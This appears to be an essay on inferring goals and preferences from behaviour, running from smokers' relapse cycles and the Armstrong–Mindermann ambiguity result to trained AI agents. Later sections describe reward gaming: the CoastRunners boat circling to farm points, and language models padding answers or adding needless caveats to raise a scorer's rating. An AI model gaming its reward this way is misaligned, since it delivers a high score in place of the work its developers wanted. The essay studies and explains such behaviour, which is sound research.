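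Their main example is a person who alternates between bingeing and dieting. Eating builds up her appetite, which fades quickly, and her weight, which fades slowly and puts her off eating. At first her appetite grows faster, and she eats more and more. Then her weight catches up and she diets until both are low and her appetite builds again. For the smoker, craving could play the role of appetite, and lung damage the role of weight. If so, the whole cycle serves one unchanging set of preferences, and neither quitting nor relapsing is a mistake.

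Dockner and Feichtinger also calculated a case in which the cycle continues indefinitely, but the consumer in it discounts the future so steeply that a reward loses more than 99.9% of its value in the time her appetite takes to fade by half. Few people who quit to protect their health in old age can discount the future that steeply. The calculation proves that a rational cycle is possible, but it gives little reason to think that smokers are in one.

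Other models also produce a rational cycle. Wirl and Feichtinger (1995) derived one in *Persistent Cyclical Consumption* from the difference between a person's own discount rate and market interest rates. Bose and Makris (2010) explained repeated relapse in *Compulsive and Addictive Consumption* by random cravings that the consumer doesn't fully understand. On their account, the smoker does her best with what she knows, and better information about her cravings would help her.

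Gruber and Köszegi kept Becker and Murphy's stock but changed the discounting. In their model, a reward *k* steps away counts for βδ^*k* of its full worth. Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β, which is less than 1, is an extra reduction for anything that isn't immediate. Suppose that a cigarette gives the smoker a pleasure of 3 at once and does damage of 4 later, that β is 0.5, and that δ is 1 to keep the sums easy. Then

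- a cigarette now is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so she smokes it;
- a cigarette tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.5, so she would rather not smoke tomorrow.

The next day, she faces the first sum again and smokes, much as the person who joined the gym went home without exercising. On this reading, she plans to stop, and relapse is a failure to carry out that plan.

A tax affects the two kinds of smoker differently. A tax worth 1.5 per cigarette lowers the value of a cigarette now to 3 − 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so she stops. She loses today's cigarette, which was worth 1 to her, but each later day without smoking is worth 0.5 to her now. If the tax lasts at least three more days, she is better off by her own present judgement. A rational addict can't gain this way, because if smoking less would have made her better off, she could have smoked less without the tax.

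### Bets, broken plans and happiness

Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, looked for evidence that would favour one reading over the other. Eight in ten American smokers said they wanted to quit. Among smokers in their last year of high school, 56% expected not to be smoking five years later, but only 31% of that group had quit by then. The forecasts of those who smoked more than a packet a day had almost no predictive value. Of those who had expected to stop, 74% were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who had expected to carry on.

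A smoker whose forecasts fail could still be rational, because she might have misjudged how strong her cravings would be. Stronger evidence comes from people who bet their friends that they will quit, or announce it widely so that a relapse will embarrass them. A rational addict might pay for something that made quitting easier, but she would gain nothing from adding a penalty for smoking, since she could already choose not to smoke.

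Gruber and Mullainathan then used national surveys that asked people how happy they were, from 1973 to 1998 in the United States and from 1985 to 1998 in Canada. States and provinces had changed their cigarette taxes at different times. Comparing smokers before and after a tax rise would have been misleading, because the tax changes who smokes and the comparison would have left out people who quit because of it. So they estimated each respondent's chance of being a smoker from age, income, education and similar facts, and tested whether likely smokers became happier relative to unlikely ones when the tax went up.

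Each extra cent of tax reduced the share of likely smokers who were unhappy by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and by 0.048 in Canada. By these figures, an American tax of 50 cents a packet would make likely smokers as happy as everyone else. That gain in happiness is about as large as the gain from moving from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest. Allowing for beer, petrol and sales taxes hardly changed the estimates.

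The size of the effect is hard to believe, since extrapolating it implies that a 60% cut in smoking would abolish unhappiness among American smokers. The direction is more credible because it was the same in two separate surveys, and it supports the self-control reading, though not every version of it. A smoker who wrongly believes that she will quit tomorrow anyway sees the tax as a pure cost, and in some other models of temptation a higher price doesn't help her resist.

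None of this required anyone to judge that smoking is bad, and the surveys could have shown likely smokers becoming less happy. But treating happiness as evidence of what people want is an assumption. A smoker might want a cigarette very much while knowing it won't make her happier.

Even if Gruber and Köszegi are right about how she discounts, that alone doesn't make the relapse a failure. The extra discount β could be a fault in how she plans, or it could be part of what she wants, because she cares more about the present than about the rest of her life. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economics paper on people whose preferences change before they act, ties the answer to the cause of the change. The earlier preferences seem to be the right measure of the person's welfare if temptation caused the change, and the later ones if the cause was something like illness or parenthood.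 But the same smoking record would fit a woman who quits and starts again at a party, probably out of temptation, and a woman who quits and starts again because she has learned that she has six months to live and her lungs no longer matter.

### Three pairings for one smoker

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a planner and a reward function, which allows for both readings. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π, so an observer who knows π still has to work out both *p* and *R*. The miner's reward function was ambiguous even though he planned perfectly. If the smoker may plan badly, every possible reward function fits, because for each one there is some planner that would produce exactly what she does.

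They set out three pairings that fit any behaviour. The table applies them to three moments in the smoker's year. In each pair of numbers, the first is the reward for smoking and the second is the reward for not smoking.

| Situation | What she does | Good planner | Contrary planner | Fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary evening | Smokes | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The morning after a coughing fit | Doesn't smoke | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
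| A party a month later | Smokes | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the smoker is a good planner, who always takes the option with the higher reward, she likes smoking when she smokes and abstaining when she abstains. If she is a contrary planner, who always takes the option with the lower reward, she hates everything she does. A third reading is that she follows a fixed habit regardless of the rewards, and that nothing matters to her.

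Watching her for longer or running experiments would only add rows to the table, and an observer could fill them in by the same rules. For example, if a tax makes her stop smoking on ordinary evenings, the reward for smoking on an ordinary evening with the tax is 0 for both planners. The reward for not smoking is 1 for the good planner and −1 for the contrary planner.

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that will produce a thing. Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's behaviour has 1,000 lines. Adding one line that tells the planner to act on the reward function turns any pairing that fits into a program for her behaviour, so no such pairing can be much shorter than 1,000 lines. The fixed habit needs those 1,000 lines, an instruction to ignore the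 rewards, and a reward function that is always zero. The other two need the same 1,000 lines and a few more to score each act and pick the highest or lowest score. All three are therefore about as simple as a pairing can be.

A sensible pairing might describe a woman who wants both her health and relief from craving, and who gives too much weight to the present. The program would also have to specify by how much, and whether drinking or company makes it worse. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that details like these add information that isn't in the behaviour, which would make the sensible pairing longer than the other three. They give the example of people who will pay more or less for something after thinking of an irrelevant number, where a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is a conjecture, and someone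 might still find a short theory of human error that disproves it.

But the observer still couldn't use simplicity to determine whether the woman wants to be well. Negating both the sensible planner and the sensible reward function produces the same behaviour as before, but now the woman wants to ruin her health and reliably defeats her own purposes. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so this explanation is almost as simple as the sensible one. One could design a programming language in which the sensible pairing was by far the shortest to write, but the designer would already need to know which pairing that was.

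Someone who wants to help the smoker but can't rule out any reward function doesn't know whether to hide her cigarettes or buy her more. For any policy the helper chooses, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison seems loose because what the smoker wants is a fact about her, even if it is hard to discover. An observer can report it without saying that anyone ought to give it to her.

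### Four ways to narrow the choice

The most common solution is to assume that people are nearly rational, meaning they usually take the better option and otherwise slip at random. This rules out the contrary planner and the fixed habit. But the smoker's slips aren't random, because she gives in at nearly every party. After enough parties, an observer who expects random slips will conclude that she wants to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes of the same kind mislead this method.

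Instead, an observer can list likely biases in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, 2015) was an early attempt to infer people's preferences and biases, such as steep discounting of the near future, at the same time. Suppose the smoker walks home the long way to avoid passing a tobacconist. Someone who simply liked cigarettes would take the short way and buy a packet, and someone who simply disliked them would take the short way and not buy one. The detour makes sense if she wants to stop but expects to give in if she passes the shop. Her behaviour can therefore be evidence of a bias, if the observer has listed that bias. Even then, it may not reveal the whole reward function, as Skalse and Abate's 2025 result about people like the gym-goer showed.

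An observer could also learn how people err in a setting where their goal is already known. Fehr and Zych (1998), in *Do Addicts Behave Rationally?*, gave people addictive preferences artificially in a laboratory, so they knew how much each person should consume to do best. The participants consistently consumed too much. An observer could use the size of that error to work out how much of the smoker's smoking is a mistake, but would have to assume that people err with cigarettes as they do in a laboratory and that the participants were really trying to do well at the task. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to have a program learn a planner from data, starting from a near-rational one. They found that this could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but that the program lost more accuracy by planning approximately than it gained.

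The observer could also ask the smoker what she wants. Speech is behaviour too, and a contrary smoker would say the opposite of what she wants, so the observer has to assume she is sincere, which seems a small assumption. Deciding when to ask her is harder, since she will praise cigarettes at the party and curse them in the morning. Answers to questions about values and happiness also vary for trivial reasons. Gruber and Mullainathan mention that people report being less happy if the survey has just asked them about dating.

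The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1971 that people also have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wishes the craving would not move her to act, while a willing addict is glad of the same craving. The observer can ask the smoker at every stage of the loop how she feels about her desire to smoke. If she always says she wishes she didn't have it, even while smoking at the party, that wish persists as her other attitudes change. This is a reason to treat quitting as her goal, whatever the observer thinks of smoking. It isn't conclusive, because her wish may itself come from other people's disapproval.

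### Which impulse belongs to the "true self"?

In everyday life, people decide what others really want without deliberately using any of these methods. One way is to treat some of a person's impulses as part of a deeper "true self" and others as superficial. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested whether observers' own values influence which impulses they assign to the true self.

In their first study, 130 people read about individuals who had changed. Some changes were for the better, some for the worse, and some neutral, such as coming to prefer a different kind of computer. Each description began with a statement that the person was different from the reader in almost every way, to discourage readers from seeing themselves in the story. Readers then chose whether the change came from the person's true self, a "surface self" made up of things learned from society or other people, or neither.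 They chose the true self more often for good changes than for bad ones.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the study with 803 Americans and got the same result, though the effect was smaller. In one item similar to the smoker's case, 65% of readers attributed the change to the true self when the person had overcome alcoholism, compared with 35% when the person had become an alcoholic. About 18% did so for someone who had switched between a Mac and a PC. The pattern didn't hold for every item. Readers were more likely to attribute a boss's change to the true self when it was for the worse than when it was for the better, at least when they had to pick one of the three answers.

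The first study can't show whose values matter, because nearly everyone agrees that alcoholism is bad. The second used changes that divide people politically. Some individuals became patriotic or religious, while others gave up sexist views or began to support environmental protection. Readers rated on a nine-point scale how far the change was the person's true self emerging. The average ratings in Lee and Feldman's replication were:

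| Readers | Change towards liberal values | Change towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The original study, with 201 people, found the same pattern, but much weaker. The effect size was 0.04 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 in the replication.

A third study by Newman and colleagues involved two conflicting impulses, as in the smoker's case. Participants all read about the same man, who was attracted to other men but believed that acting on the attraction was wrong. According to *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, liberals tended to see the attraction as part of his true self, while conservatives tended to see the belief that way.

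*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) connects these beliefs with judgements about what a person values and whether they have shown weakness of will. If this applies to smoking, an observer who disapproves of it will be quicker to call the relapse weakness, while one who is tired of health campaigns may think the smoker has stopped pretending to want to quit.

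These experiments are the best evidence that people rank the stages by their own values and infer what the person wants from that ranking, as step 5 of the argument describes. They also fit Armstrong and Mindermann's remark that anyone who splits behaviour into a planner and a reward function reveals something about their own culture and personality. But the readers knew how the person had been before and after the change, and almost nothing about any regrets, bets or detours. People who have only the order of events may well fall back on their values, whereas a friend who has watched the smoker take the long way home for a month has better evidence. "True self" may also mean something other than "goal", since a reader could think that an alcoholic desperately wants a drink and still deny that the wish belongs to his true self.

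### Charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that nobody could interpret another person without assuming a good deal about them. He imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of a stranger's language and has to work out from her behaviour what she believes, what she wants and what her words mean. An error about one of these can hide an error about another. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has a similar problem, with two unknowns instead of three.

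Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that the stranger is mostly consistent, is mostly right about plain facts, and mostly wants things whose appeal the interpreter can understand. In his 1970 essay *Mental Events*, he wrote that we look for a theory on which the other person is "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by our own lights. He thought this assumption was necessary, not just kind, because if nothing a creature did made sense on these terms, we would have no grounds for thinking that it had strange beliefs and desires rather than none.

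The principle of charity rules out all three pairings in the table. The contrary smoker hates everything she does, including what she does to escape the other things she hates. The smoker with a fixed habit wants nothing, yet she makes bets and explains them. The smoker who always likes whatever she is doing must be lying or deluded whenever she says she wishes she could stop.

Charity helps much less in choosing between Becker and Murphy's smoker and Gruber and Köszegi's, because an interpreter can see the point of both a cigarette and a healthy old age. If charity means finding the smoker's actions as reasonable as possible, it favours the theory on which relapse is part of a good plan. If it means taking what she says about herself to be true, it favours the theory on which she has failed, because that is how she describes the relapse. Davidson accepted that people sometimes act against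 their better judgement, so he would not have insisted that the relapse must be reasonable.

A defender of the argument about cycles could point to the phrase "lover of the good", where "good" means good by the interpreter's own standards. The interpreter has to bring in a view of what is worth wanting before knowing what this particular person wants. If every interpretation depends on charity, then no one can identify anybody's goals without some values, and the argument is right to that extent.

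But the principle applies to a person's life as a whole and does not rank one stage of a cycle above another. It can't justify the inference that because health is good, the smoker must really want to quit. Someone who finds smoking disgusting could follow Davidson faithfully and still conclude that another woman wants to smoke, if she has never tried to stop, says she enjoys it, and buys ten cartons the day before the tax goes up.

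## The boat that circles: inferring what a trained machine is after

We can ask the smoker what she wants, but some agents can't answer questions. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that researchers had trained to steer a speedboat in CoastRunners, a computer game in which boats race around a course. The program steered the boat into an isolated lagoon and kept turning in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets and timing its laps to reach them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The program didn't finish the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

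The program was trained by reinforcement learning, in which trial and error gradually changes an agent's behaviour so that it earns more reward. The reward was the game's score. Players score by hitting targets along the course, not directly by making progress, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

Suppose someone sees only a film of the lagoon, with the score hidden. The circling fits at least five goals:

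- scoring as many points as possible
- knocking over all three targets, whatever they are worth
- knocking over one of the targets, with the other two merely on the way round
- staying away from the race
- driving in circles.

We can't tell from the film which of these is the goal, just as we can't tell from the miner's diary whether the goal is work, supper or sleep. The researchers could still name the goal, because they had chosen the reward. Their choice was a fact about the past, like the mining company's plan. The circling survived training because it raised the score, and nobody had to believe that points were worth having in order to find this out.

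A value judgement would have given the wrong answer. Most people, including the researchers, thought the point of the game was to finish the race quickly. An observer who shared that opinion would have mistaken the circling for a failed attempt at racing. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as an extra reward meant to help the agent learn to race, and notes that such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they take the form of potential shaping. Under potential shaping, a boat would gain nothing by going round again.

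But the training reward doesn't always reveal what the trained program pursues. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described agents trained on a game in which the coin they were rewarded for reaching always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right end. Training had selected them for getting the coin, but they had learned to go right, much as the plankton that escape predators may be seeking a constant level of light.

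The boat could have learned a similar habit. If it kept circling after the targets stopped reappearing, the points would still explain why it learned to circle, but its behaviour would look more like that of the rat with 500 rewarded presses than the pursuit of a score.

### When the movement seems to be the goal

An observer who can't find an outcome that explains the circling may conclude that the boat circles for the sake of circling. Schachner and Carey (2013) found in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions* that people readily draw this kind of conclusion. They showed people a cartoon character, Tim, who jumped, moved to one side and back, jumped again, moved to the other side and back, and then repeated part of the sequence.

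In one version, Tim was surrounded by coloured balls and boxes, and his movements put each ball into the box of the same colour. All 26 people who saw this version said he intended to sort the balls. Another 102 people saw the same movements in an empty space. Of these, 50 said Tim intended just to make the movements, and 33 suggested a goal beyond them, such as reaching something above him. Only two said he had no intention.

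These answers also matched what people expected Tim to do next. The last ball belonged in the box on the left, but continuing the pattern meant going right. Of the 43 people who had named only the movements as his goal, 36 expected the pattern to continue, compared with 2 of the 26 who had seen the balls. In another experiment, Tim seemed to be asleep while a machine pushed him along the same path. None of the 30 people who saw this thought the movements were his goal.

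Schachner and Carey explain the results by how much each hypothesis rules out. Suppose a computer prints either only even numbers or only powers of two, and it prints 16 and 64. Both hypotheses fit, but powers of two is the better guess, because a computer that could print any even number would probably have printed something else. Similarly, some movement-based goal will fit whatever Tim does, so people should prefer an outside goal if his movements are an efficient way to achieve it.

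This method requires some idea of what characters like Tim are likely to want, but not of what is worth wanting. Few people who thought he was sorting balls probably considered it important. Tim's movements were also roughly cyclical, and people who saw no goal beyond the routine typically described the routine itself as his goal, without picking out one step as the purpose of the others.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

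The explanation "it does this in order to do this" is suspect because it fits any behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a more general version of this point in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, and who looks for a goal and a set of beliefs that would make this behaviour optimal. The goal is an event that the system tries to bring about at least once, and the beliefs describe an environment that may be nothing like the real one.

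McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind. If the system never acts at random, there is even an interpretation on which its actual behaviour is the only optimal one. The theorist can attribute to the system the belief that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently destroy its chance of success. On this interpretation, the boat believes that it can succeed only if it circles exactly as it does. The theorist could attribute the same kind of belief to a marble rolling downhill.

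This ambiguity is worse than the one in the miner's case, where the observer knew how each stage led to the next and assumed the miner knew it too. Armstrong and Mindermann made every reward function fit the agent's behaviour by allowing that the agent might plan badly. Here the agent plans perfectly, but the theorist can attribute any beliefs to it.

Under this framework, even a goal that the agent needs to achieve only once can explain endless repetition, because the agent can't necessarily see whether it has succeeded. Suppose the agent steering the boat believes that each lap has a one in ten chance of winning a hidden prize, and that only the first win counts. It may already have won, in which case nothing it does now matters. If it hasn't, another lap is its best chance. It should therefore act as if it hasn't won yet and go round again, however many laps it has completed.

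McGregor and colleagues suspect that the belief they use in their proof would rarely help to explain a real agent, but their framework has no way to rank one interpretation above another. An observer who already knows either the agent's goal or its beliefs has a much easier task. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example in which the agent's known goal is to cure a patient. The agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. If the agent switches treatments when the condition becomes 30% likely, it must expect the two to do equally well at that point, so the observer can infer something about its estimates of their effects.

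### Measuring goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) based a numerical measure on this idea. In one of their examples, cheese is either to the left or to the right of a mouse, and the mouse walks towards it 80% of the time. Calculating the mouse's goal-directedness takes four steps.

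1. Choose an outcome to test, in this case getting the cheese.
2. Work out how an agent would behave at each level of success in getting the cheese, assuming that it is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Find the level that best predicts the mouse. Here it is an agent that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.
4. Compare these predictions with guesswork, using the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually did.

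The model's average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the average for guesswork is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get 0.69, the highest possible score in this situation.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the levels in the second step include those worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. But to infer what the mouse wants from the sign, we have to assume, as with the rat, that it isn't reliably doing the opposite of what would suit it.

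The measure is less useful for telling means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent's decisions can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome will be at least as high as its score for the later one. For example, if the miner's decision to go to work affects his supper only by getting the shift done, he will score at least as high for the shift as for the supper, even if he hates the work.

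One of their experiments shows that the best prediction can also come from the wrong goal. An agent had to cross a small windy grid to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the goal area, the agent's score for the true reward fell, because more ways of behaving would have done well. When a program searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed higher. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so its goal seemed to be that part alone, although the reward was the same throughout.

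The result also depends on which outcomes the observer tests. Any agent that never acts at random can get the highest possible score if its own actions count as outcomes, so the boat could score perfectly for driving in circles. To avoid this, the observer has to exclude actions from the possible goals. This restricts the form of the model without treating any target as better than another.

### Does a good fit show anything about the agent?

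Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not that the system has a goal. They ask whether the mouse wants this particular cheese, any cheese, or just a full stomach. The observer has to decide how finely to divide the possible goals before measuring anything. If two mice are competing for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, which a single-agent model leaves out.

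Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about finding goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify each network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The program did no better than chance. They think this is because very different networks can pursue the same goal. But they tested only two kinds of program on the raw weights, and other researchers have had more success using the activity inside a network while it is working.

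They are right that the fit depends partly on the model, but it also depends on the system, so we can still learn about the system from the fit, just as we can learn the size of a foot by trying on shoes.

New situations provide the best evidence of the boat's goal. Any number of goals can fit the laps it has already completed. If someone then moves the targets, the hypothesis that the boat's goal is to hit them predicts a new route, and that prediction could turn out to be false. The hypothesis that the boat must do exactly what it does predicts nothing until someone has watched it with the new layout. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changes of this kind could separate true goals from spurious ones. Goals that make the same predictions in every situation anyone tries can't be told apart this way, but an observer can rule out others without deciding which goal is worthwhile.

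Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful in practice. They recommend observing agents in realistic simulations, which would also allow tests like these.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) describes a similar test on language models, the programs behind chatbots. The models played three games in which a player's interests can conflict with the group's, such as sharing a resource without exhausting it. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight the models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also used them to estimate flaws in the models' decisions, such as looking only one step ahead or repeating the last move.

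The estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others, but estimates from 15 standard tests of preferences did not do so consistently. This suggests that the games measured something about the models that the standard tests did not. However, the researchers had told the models to play characters with particular priorities, and some of the agreement between games may come from the models following the same instructions in each one. The method assumes that only four kinds of outcome matter and that the models make only certain kinds of mistakes, but it doesn't assume that any of the outcomes is better than the others.

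### Recovering a language model's reward

Developers often train language models with a reward too. A separate program scores the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. As in CoastRunners, the score may not measure what the developers care about. If longer answers tend to score higher, for example, the model may learn to pad its answers. Someone who can't see the scoring program might want to infer the reward from the model's behaviour.

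Several teams have tested whether this is possible on models whose training reward they already knew. They gave the same prompts to a model before and after training, and looked for a reward function that would score the later responses higher. Because the prompts were the same, differences between the responses should mostly reflect the training.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) recovered rewards from two small models trained to write less toxic text. These rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy.

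In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimated a range of possible reward functions, narrowed it over five batches of comparisons, and used the recovered reward to retrain the original model. A model trained on the reward from the first batch avoided toxic words by writing broken, off-topic text, but rewards from later batches reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward had. Helpfulness was harder to recover. The inferred reward identified the right response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

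A narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate, however. Bou and colleagues considered only rewards that are weighted sums of a fixed list of text features. If the true reward has some other form, more data could narrow the range around a wrong answer.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used a more flexible reward function. Their program learned to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contained four responses from the original model. The method assumes a standard form of training, which rewards high scores but penalises large departures from the original model. In that case,

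reward = β × ln(probability after training / probability before) + a constant for each prompt,

where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, a response that training made ten times as likely has a reward 2.3 higher than a response to the same prompt whose probability didn't change.

They tested the method on five known rewards. The recovered rewards ranked responses in much the same order as the true ones, with an average correlation of 0.865 (1 would be an exact match). They also trained new models on the recovered rewards. Another language model compared the new models' responses with the originals' and chose the new ones 46 to 49% of the time, so the two were hard to tell apart.

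The constant in the formula can be any number and can differ between prompts, much as the miner's reward function had one free number for each stage. Comparing answers to the same prompt therefore can't show whether the model gets more reward from questions about cooking or about chess. This matters little here, because the model doesn't choose its prompts.

These methods also avoid the main difficulty with cycles because they treat each response as a single choice, with no later stage to which the reward could move. The difficulty returns if we look at how a model builds a response piece by piece. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, the log probabilities a model gives to successive pieces of text combine the reward for the task with potential shaping.

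### Where judgements of worth come in

Most of the assumptions behind these methods concern the form of the model. For example, the reward may have to be a weighted sum, or the training may have to follow a certain recipe. Treating the trained model's responses as the preferred ones is also a claim about what the training rewarded rather than a judgement of worth, and it would apply equally to a model trained to be abusive.

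Joselowitz and colleagues did make a value judgement. In a small demonstration, they used only non-toxic responses from the trained model as good examples and only toxic responses from the original model as bad ones. If training had accidentally taught the model to favour a particular insult, this selection would have removed the evidence. They also penalised the recovered reward twice as steeply for scoring a toxic response higher, to make it especially sensitive to undesirable behaviour.

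Beigi and colleagues left such judgements until after they had recovered the reward. They then broke it down into features and looked for those responsible for reward hacking, meaning high scores that don't reflect real quality. This step needed perhaps 100 to 500 examples already labelled as hacked, but they had recovered the reward without those labels. In a test on models that favoured long answers, they found 22 suspicious features, including unnecessary caveats and repetition. Similarly, we can discover that the boat earned points by circling before we decide whether that was bad.

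### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a language model as it chooses. The model gives a raw score to every possible next piece of text, then turns the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model has to answer with a single piece of text, such as an option's label, this conversion follows exactly a rule that economists use for noisy human choices. The noisy miner follows the same rule when he decides whether to leave the camp. The paper therefore treats the raw scores as preferences, and estimates attitudes to risk that differ almost fourfold between model families.

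The rule was an assumption about the miner's psychology, but it is a fact about how a language model works. Calling the scores preferences is still an interpretation, since a model might favour option A partly because A is a more common answer in its training text.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looked for the goal itself inside a language model finding its way across a grid. From the model's internal activity, the researchers could decode a rough map that included the model's own position and the location of the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The map is closer to the builder's idea of a shed than anything in the egg is, but decoding a location doesn't prove that the model uses it to choose its moves.

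Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, estimated a model's beliefs and values separately. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal square on a nine-by-nine grid. Over 3,194 decisions, the researchers decoded its apparent belief about its position from its internal activity, and inferred how much it valued each situation from its moves. The inferred values predicted 29.2% of new moves when the model had to answer at once and 45.2% when it could reason first, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions.

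They then measured how much value the model lost by not choosing the best move according to its own apparent beliefs. Reasoning reduced this loss from 0.467 to 0.268 on average, although the decoded beliefs became less precise. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to move into it. An observer who assumed the model always acted on its beliefs might conclude that its goal was to hit walls.

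Okcu and colleagues don't tell the program that the goal square is worth reaching, but they do assume that values are weighted sums of features of the model's internal activity, and that each choice depends only on the value of the next situation. Since the inferred values predicted fewer than half of the moves, some of the apparent gap between belief and action may come from errors in those values. But the same kind of value function worked substantially better when they fitted it to the moves of a perfect planner, so the language model's inconsistency probably accounts for part of the poor fit.
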